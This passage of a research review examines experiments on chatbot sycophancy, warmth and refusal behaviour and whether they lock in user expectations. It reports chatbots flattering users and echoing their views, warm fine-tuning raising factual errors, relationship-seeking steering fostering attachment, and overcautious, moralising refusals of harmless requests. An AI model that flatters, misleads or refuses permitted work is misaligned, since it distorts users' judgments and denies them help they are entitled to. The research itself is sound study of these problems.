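The researchers recruited 1,364 people for the three-week trial, matching the American population on age, gender and ethnicity. They assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, each with at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions. About 84% of the people assigned to a chatbot completed every session.

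| Outcome after or during three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) | 0.20 |
| How much better people understood them than the chatbot did | Smaller gap (0.13 against 0.56 points) | 0.25 |
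| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's own life | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.08) | 0.11 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | −0.03 |

The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, which looks more like an initial liking than a growing dependence. Participants did feel increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot over the weeks, though the increase was steeper in the sycophantic group. How good they felt after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly.

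Of the results in these experiments, the drop in social satisfaction comes closest to showing a moving reference point. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. In support of this, the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot accounted for 41% of the effect in their statistical analysis. A further study of 1,099 people tested whether the chatbot had instead turned people against those they were quarrelling with, and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. However, satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the effect was small. The result also concerns how people judged other humans, and they may not hold the next chatbot to the same standard.

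In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, labelled only Model A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most want to go on talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Participants did not favour the chatbot they talked to first. This is slight evidence against the idea that people prefer what is familiar, but three turns are hardly enough to form a habit.

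### Advice on economic decisions

A third experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had different results. It gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated ordinary products like ChatGPT, and its slant was about average compared with 102 other models. The second had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

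Both chatbots were sycophantic. Of the baseline chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the participant's initial leaning, and the extra instruction raised this to 77%. The baseline chatbot nevertheless brought people's decisions closer together. Without advice, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and a conversation with the baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that sycophantic advice would push people further apart.

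After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future task. The choice could have real consequences, because the researchers acted on one answer from each of a randomly chosen 1% of participants. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. All three differences are tiny, and the last was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The underlying model mattered more. Participants didn't know which model they had, but were about five percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on GPT-4o.

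These results suggest that people's appetite for flattery has limits, but they do not show that people would welcome less of it, because the experiment did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline.

### Whether users discount what they are used to

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple model to suggest that slanted advice brought people together because users know chatbots tend to agree with them and adjust for it, much as an employer discounts the praise in a reference letter.

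Suppose two people each have $100 to invest. Ann is inclined to put $70 into shares and Ben $30. The chatbot's honest estimate for both is $50, but it shifts its advice $10 towards each user's view, so it recommends $60 to Ann and $40 to Ben. If both expect this shift, they can work out that the honest estimate is $50. If they then give equal weight to that estimate and their own view, Ann puts $60 into shares and Ben $40. The gap between them has halved from $40 to $20, despite the flattery.

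In general, if D is the initial gap, w the weight users give to advice, β the actual shading and b the shading they expect, the gap changes by

w × [2(β − b) − D].

Flattery has an effect only when it differs from what users are used to, because β − b is zero when they expect the right amount of shading. If the chatbot starts to shade its advice by $20 while Ann and Ben still expect $10, the gap shrinks only to $30. This matches the weaker effect of the more sycophantic chatbot.

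The formula also applies when a developer removes the flattery. Suppose the chatbot now honestly tells everyone $50, while Ann and Ben still expect $10 of shading. Ann takes the $50 as a polite version of $40, and Ben takes it as a polite version of $60. Each hears more disagreement than the chatbot intended, and the gap falls to $10. A newcomer who expected no shading would take the $50 at face value. So people accustomed to sycophancy could find a plainer model harsh even if they had never enjoyed the compliments. The misreading would be temporary, ending once they learned how the new model talks.

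The evidence that people discount slanted advice is indirect. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less (p = 0.02), as expected if experience teaches people to allow for the slant. But frequent users may also ask better questions or take advice more seriously. Convergence alone doesn't prove discounting either, because even slanted advice contains some information. If Ann and Ben took the baseline advice at face value, they would still end up closer than they began, at $65 and $35.

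Other experiments suggest that many users don't notice when a chatbot is slanted towards their views. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", although it was only echoing them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. However, people can recognise heavy flattery when researchers ask about it. In one test in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the ratings of deliberately sycophantic and deliberately restrained chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations.

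Users who know that a chatbot is sycophantic may still be swayed by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, some of them after seeing a warning. The labels changed people's view of the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but didn't reduce its influence on them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated ideally rational users who suspected sycophancy but didn't know how strong it was. These users formed confident false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting ones, but still sometimes did. Months of experience may teach users to discount flattery in a way that a warning can't, but neither study measured that learning directly.

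### Why the preferences seem to conflict

People preferred the more agreeable chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim, but slightly disliked it in the one by Conlon and Schwardmann. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference. Someone describing a row with a sister may want understanding, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did ask for AI help more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones.

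People also mark chatbots down for plain speaking on public issues. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was a default with no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers about politics higher and were more willing to use the AI again.

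The amount of sycophancy explains the conflict better. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the default and either of the sycophantic versions, although the versions behaved very differently. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right one 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. Set side by side, the experiments compare different parts of the same range:

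| Experiment | Less sycophantic option | More sycophantic option | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproves of the user | About the usual commercial level | More sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Neutral, or challenging | Supports the user's views | More sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy first | Default | More sycophantic |
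| Naveed and Fain | Default | Two sycophantic versions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | Pushed beyond the default | Less sycophantic, by a little |

Approval seems to rise with sycophancy up to about the level of today's chatbots, then level off or dip. Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar limit in an experiment with 224 people. When a chatbot was already friendly, adding sycophancy made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. The levelling-off is less certain than the rise. With about fifty people for each version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference, and satisfaction with the default averaged 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for higher ratings. They also didn't separate agreement from tone, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower because it sounded cold.

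Incentives explain less, since the unpaid ratings in the economic experiment agreed with the incentivised choice. The experiment gave no sign that people praise flattery in surveys but avoid it when the choice counts, though the choice had only a small chance of affecting one short conversation. Participants' behaviour, as opposed to their stated views, varied little between chatbots. Ibrahim's participants were no more likely to drop out of the trial if they had the challenging version, and Naveed and Fain's exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first version as with the others. Both groups were paid, however, so they had a reason to carry on with a chatbot they disliked. A company can watch unpaid users instead, as OpenAI did when it A/B tested a sycophantic update in April 2025.

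The pattern in the table is ambiguous evidence for the claim about lock-in. Users object when sycophancy falls below the usual level and gain little when it rises above it. Loss aversion would produce this pattern if people judged chatbots against the one they already use, but so would a general preference for a moderate amount of agreement, if companies had found that amount by trial and error. Conlon and Schwardmann lean towards the second explanation. Nearly all these participants had used ordinary chatbots before, so the usual level of sycophancy was also the level they were used to, and the comparisons don't show which explanation is correct.

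### Moving people from one chatbot to another

Randomly switching people between chatbots would separate habit from liking. Ibrahim's trial completed the first half of such a test, with one group using a sycophantic chatbot and another using a neutral one. If both groups had then used the neutral chatbot for another week, the difference in their ratings would have shown whether sycophancy makes people harder to please. The trial did not include that step, and a search of preprints and the web found no other experiment that did.

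So it remains untested whether people used to sycophancy penalise a later, less sycophantic model more than newcomers do. Three weeks of compliments could even have the opposite effect, if people tire of them and welcome the neutral chatbot.

Measuring decisions as well as ratings would help distinguish people who have learned to discount flattery from those who merely miss it. People who discount flattery should overcorrect at first, moving further from their initial leaning than newcomers who get the same advice. People who merely miss the compliments should give lower ratings without this shift in their decisions. Repeating both measures over several weeks would show how quickly either reaction fades.

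Participants in the economic experiment did switch between chatbots, using both versions in random order over about an hour. The effect on their decisions showed no trend from the first task to the tenth, so a few minutes with the more sycophantic version apparently didn't change how people used the next version's advice. The result could be different for habits that take months to form.

If the extra disappointment were about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the effects in the three-week trial, a proper test would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers would also have to account for the chatbots that participants use at home. Someone who spends ten minutes a day with a neutral research chatbot and an hour with a flattering commercial one is not really a newcomer to flattery, and including such people would make the effect of habit look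 smaller than it is.

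## Experiments on warmth and attachment

The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots kept their tone the same and varied how much they agreed with people. Other researchers have varied how personal, expressive and friendly a chatbot is. Their results are relevant to whether people come to miss a manner that they at first merely enjoyed.

### The OpenAI and MIT study

ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode prompted OpenAI's first research on attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that outside testers with early access to the mode in 2024 said "thank you" to it more often, and "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long experiment.

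In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, during which they sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, then measured loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. The assigned versions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on average, whichever version they had.

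The link with heavy use doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because participants chose how long to talk. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot, long use may make that person lonelier, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Months passed before OpenAI acted on the safety researchers' idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break.

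The finding that the voices had no effect is more relevant to the lock-in claim, but it is weak evidence that a friendly manner doesn't matter, because an expressive voice is only a small part of a personal manner. A chatbot can sound lively without saying anything personal.

### Setting the manner on a scale

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a much more precise way to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking, which in their study covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, increasing self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Researchers can request this behaviour in a system prompt, but a user can undo it by telling the chatbot to be more businesslike, so the team altered the model's internal calculations instead.

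A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues made and used theirs as follows:

1. They had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one to the same message.
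2. They left the chatbot's model unchanged and searched for a single vector, v. Adding v had to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting v had to do the reverse.
3. They repeated the search at different layers and in two sizes of model, then picked a vector that changed the manner a lot and damaged coherence little. It belonged to layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.
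4. During conversations, they replaced the activations a at that layer with a + λv.

The number λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model's activations. At 0 the model behaves normally, at +1 they add the whole vector, and at −1 they subtract it. If the activations were (2.0, 5.0) and the vector (0.4, −0.6), a λ of +0.5 would give (2.2, 4.7) and a λ of −1 would give (1.6, 5.6). The real lists have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

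In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived more relationship-seeking with each step up the scale and noticed little loss of coherence. The steered model's style was also hard to override. When simulated users demanded a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that had only a prompt shifted by about 4 points.

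Raising λ had the side effect of increasing the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The relationship-seeking chatbots were therefore also more sycophantic, and the trials can't fully separate people's reactions to the two traits.

The main trial involved 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

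A second trial gave another 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them about a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons between settings within either one.

The main results compare the two positive settings with the two negative ones, called "cooler" below. All scales run from 0 to 100.

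| Outcome in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking minus cooler | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 on average | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Steady |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 on average | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 on average | Fell in all groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking |
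| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 on average | No significant trend after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 at the end | Measured only before and after |

### Liking

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cooler versions rose by 0.19. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions lost about 3.2 points and the cooler versions gained about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise in the cooler chatbots' ratings.

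Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the versions and stayed flat, so it is unlikely that the cooler chatbots improved relative to the warmer ones because participants learned to use them better. The effect of emotional topics followed a similar course to that of the relationship-seeking manner. In the first session, emotional conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about policy, but averaged over the month they were no more engaging.

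Ratings peaked at λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues liken this drop to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human, but they did not test that explanation. They also estimate that the median model released in 2025 would sit at about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already near the most popular setting.

This peak, like the levelling-off in the flattery experiments, could reflect either a general preference or familiarity with existing chatbots. If familiarity explains it, it should move as chatbots change.

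### Wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but someone can still want to open an app months after it stopped amusing them.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, including the cooler ones. It rose by an extra 0.6 points a week for each one-unit increase in λ, an effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Over the month, this amounts to a difference of less than 2 points between the −0.5 and +0.5 settings.

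Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot permanently. Earlier weeks had ended with only a weekend's break. The rise may therefore reflect people's reaction to an imminent loss more than a steadily growing bond, though companies also face that reaction when they announce that a model will be withdrawn.

People's intention to seek AI companionship is stronger evidence that a chatbot's behaviour shapes what they want later. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek it than those who had used the cooler ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Versions were assigned at random, so differences in prior taste can't explain the result. It suggests that how much people like warmth depends partly on the chatbot they have been using. In the single-session trial,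 the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference a month later.

The result can still be explained without a habit. A person who had never considered talking to a chatbot about a bad day may have discovered that it was pleasant. The result also rests on what participants said about their future behaviour, and nobody checked what they did afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues found that by the first weekly survey, people with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot already saw it as more of a friend, and the difference then held steady. After a month, but not after a single session, people who had used these versions also thought it more likely that AI systems in general really are conscious, by 4.9 points, though most participants still doubted it. This is better evidence than the ratings that early chatbot behaviour shapes user expectations, because a few weeks with one chatbot changed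 people's beliefs about others.

The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. But the relationship-seeking versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cooler ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. Of those, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some people probably said goodbye out of courtesy, as they would to a colleague they don't much like.

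For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of "dependency", and estimate that it appeared in one extra person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cooler one. The estimate rose to one in 11 when they compared a relationship-seeking chatbot that discussed emotional topics with a cooler one that discussed policy. The label sounds more alarming than the measure behind it, because the main analysis sorted people by the direction of their trends, however slight. The most common pattern, at 45%, was for liking and wanting to rise together.

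A summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, goes further and uses the term "addiction-like patterns", but Kirk and colleagues point out differences from addiction. The most strongly relationship-seeking versions put people off, and a month of relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this effect also shrank over the month. These results are also a reason for caution about the OpenAI and MIT finding, because when people were randomly assigned a more or less personal chatbot, the more personal one did not make them lonelier.

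### What a developer could infer

The friendly version's advantage in engagingness over the plainer one fell from 11 points in first conversations to 4 a month later, so a company that looked only at first conversations would overestimate its lasting advantage. Kirk and colleagues infer that training on short-term ratings may explain why chatbots have become so sociable and sycophantic. They measured the fading advantage directly, but did not train models on early and late ratings to see whether the results differed.

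The paper also suggests that relationship-seeking chatbots may create their own demand, because people who felt more separation distress were more likely to intend to seek AI companionship. This is only a correlation, and people already drawn to the idea of an AI companion would probably score higher on both measures.

Loss aversion is another possible explanation for why users stay attached to a warm model after their enjoyment of it fades. If friendliness has become their reference point, they may protest fiercely against a cooler model even though the warm one had stopped giving them much pleasure. Boredom would also make enjoyment fade, but users who had merely grown tired of the model's jokes would not miss them.

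The separation distress question was about losing the chatbot altogether, which people can dread without caring about its manner, so the distress may not count against boredom. Users of the companion app Replika did grieve when an update changed its manner, but they had chosen the app, and many had grown close to it long before. Kirk and colleagues' participants were randomly assigned a chatbot and kept the same version throughout, so none of them experienced a change of manner. The steering vector from that trial would suit the switching experiment described earlier, because it can make a chatbot's manner less warm while leaving its performance on most tasks almost unchanged.

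The growing approval of the cooler versions is the most encouraging result for a developer that wants to change course. Kirk and colleagues see it as grounds for optimism that users can come to like more functional chatbots. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because participants met the cooler chatbot as a new product in a study, whereas users whose familiar app becomes cooler lose something they had. However, many participants already knew general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. If these were typical models of the time, the cooler versions were less friendly than what those participants were used to, and they adjusted anyway.

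Participants were also paid to return. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the last session, with no difference between versions. In ordinary life, a user who finds a new model cold in the first week can cancel before the second, so adaptation makes a correction less disruptive only for people who stay long enough to adapt.

In the invented example of the developer choosing a level of warmth, a patient company could move close to its ideal because users adjusted fully. The trial suggests that users adjust partially, with 62% of the gap in engagingness gone after a month. If the gap kept shrinking linearly, it would close in about 12 more sessions. It could just as well level off and leave a few points of lasting preference for the friendlier manner, which would be ordinary demand.

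Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found it, although they clearly noticed when it had this access. People also tended to think that relationship-seeking versions remembered them even when those versions had no memory. Over a month, at least, a chatbot's manner did more to make it appealing than its record of what the user had told it. This is some evidence against explaining attachment mainly by saved history, though a user with two years of saved history has much more to lose than one with a month of it.

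### Warmth and mistakes

None of this amounts to lock-in unless the developer has a reason to want less warmth. OpenAI approves of warmth in its Model Spec, and Kirk and colleagues found no harm to wellbeing from relationship-seeking. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) provides a better reason. The paper tests whether a model makes more factual mistakes after learning a warmer style.

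The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, which means they trained them further, on the rewritten replies. Four were open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the fifth was GPT-4o.

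To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a measure that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

The original and warm models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The team's web page about the study gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and explain its appeal.

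The gap widened when the questions included a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
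| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase for plain questions on any of the four tasks. The averages are the better guide to what a typical user would encounter. They are still substantial, since an extra 7 points can more than double a low error rate.

Several checks suggest that the warmth itself was responsible for the higher error rates. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning,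 had an effect similar to that of warm fine-tuning, but smaller and less consistent.

The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included only two models in the cold comparison. Adding GPT-4o in a later version reduced the share of comparisons in which cold models did significantly better than warm ones from around 90% to 79%. The main results barely changed, but the title became more cautious, replacing "makes" with "can reduce".

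Part of the increase in sycophancy may come from how the researchers defined warmth. Their warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so training the models to be kind also trained them to do something close to agreeing. Because of the instruction to preserve the facts, the training replies should not have endorsed false claims, but a model could still have learned from them that users like agreement. The experiment also used fairly simple fine-tuning, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies with more elaborate methods may see different results.

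The fourth link of the claim depends partly on how tightly warmth and sycophancy are connected. If a developer can remove unearned praise and keep the friendly tone, users' attachment to that tone need not prevent the change. If the two come together, a company that restores a familiar warmth it considers harmless, in order to calm its customers, may also bring back mistakes it meant to eliminate.

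Research on models' internal workings gives some reason to suspect that warmth and sycophancy are connected. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Geometry of Yes* describes experiments of this kind in which steering vectors for "loving", "happy" and "calm" were associated with sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

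But the link between warmth and inaccuracy under today's training methods need not be permanent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who preferred pleasant answers to correct ones. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of friendly disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

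## Experiments on refusals and disagreement

People tend to enjoy warmth and moderate flattery, so they might object to losing them. Hardly anyone likes being refused, but early refusal behaviour could still produce lock-in. Users accustomed to a chatbot that does what they ask may resist if its developer later tries to limit some requests. A developer that decides its early refusals were excessive may find that users have already learned not to ask.

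### From stock apologies to partial answers

Many of ChatGPT's refusals in 2022 and 2023 began with "As an AI language model, I cannot", and some went on to lecture briefly about ethics. Users complained that chatbots refused harmless requests and preached at people who had done nothing wrong. Researchers soon built tests for overcaution. One of them, XSTest (2023), includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

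Some of this overcaution came from the way developers trained their models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older method, which taught the model either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. Under OpenAI's old rules on crime, the model refused requests that too closely resembled requests for advice on wrongdoing, so it could refuse a novelist curious about car theft as well as a thief. Yuan and colleagues consider the method appropriate for early models such as the original GPT-4. It worked badly in subjects like biology and computer security, where a general explanation is usually harmless but detailed instructions may not be.

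OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. It now trains the model by assessing the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model learns to choose among answering fully, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and declining politely with a brief reason and some alternatives. For example, the new rules allow a broad overview of well-known car theft methods.

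During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related request gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose that detailed instructions for a crime score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Their reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but helps very little, so its reward might be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. A clear reason or a useful alternative also raises the helpfulness score, so a model that has to decline the whole request can still get a higher reward than it would for a stock apology.

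To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in whether they used this method or refusal training. Human reviewers compared the versions' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which version wrote which answer. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. The reviewers were hired and read isolated replies, so the result doesn't show how ChatGPT's regular users reacted to the change.

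*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a steering method that keeps a model's refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

The early wording of refusals did not last. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the replies. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models they compared over time, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas its successors more often criticised the request and suggested an alternative. This change does not count against the lock-in claim, because probably few users were attached to the old apologies.

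Preaching in refusals has lasted longer. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, as did 92% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Some moral language may be reasonable when a request really is harmful, but Li and colleagues also found disapproval in around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. User demand can't explain why the preaching has continued, so training or company policy is a more likely cause.

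### How much the style of a refusal matters

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews user studies, which generally find that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives over bare refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how strong this preference is and whether it depends on the user's intent.

In the experiment, 480 Americans each went through eight short exchanges with a chatbot. The questions were neutral, but participants were given a motive to imagine for each one. A request for classic jokes, for example, came from either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material to offend people. For half the participants, the chatbot answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the other half it did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance,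 using five strategies. Participants rated every reply on seven-point scales, and the table gives the average difference from full compliance.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Satisfaction | Willingness to use it again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
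| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague or general information without saying that it is holding back | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explaining a refusal recovered less than a quarter of the satisfaction lost to a flat refusal, while partial compliance recovered more than half. Part of the reason may be that people didn't realise the chatbot was refusing. They rated partial compliance only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a direct refusal, and found it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. OpenAI's approach is more candid. In the example Yuan and colleagues give, GPT-5 states what it won't help with before offering alternatives. Developers therefore can't assume that users would like an open partial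 answer as much as a disguised one.

The imagined motive made almost no difference to satisfaction, with an effect size that rounded to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but it reads the terms of a regression separately, which the design doesn't allow. Participants with a harmless motive got a refusal only in the group where the chatbot refused the wrong people, so the regression can't separate the effect of the motive from that of the mistake. Adding the terms together gives the more intuitive result that people with a harmless motive were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a flat refusal than people with a malicious one, and that the two groups liked partial compliance equally.

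In Zheng and colleagues' study, the best predictor of satisfaction was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations, with an effect size of 0.73. This is weaker evidence that expectations drive reactions than it looks, because participants rated the match after reading the reply, on the same form as their satisfaction. Someone annoyed by a refusal would probably mark both low. The expectations question also concerned how much information the chatbot "should" share, which is closer to what people feel entitled to than to what they predict. The researchers did not measure or vary participants' past experience with chatbots, so the result can't show where the expectations came from.

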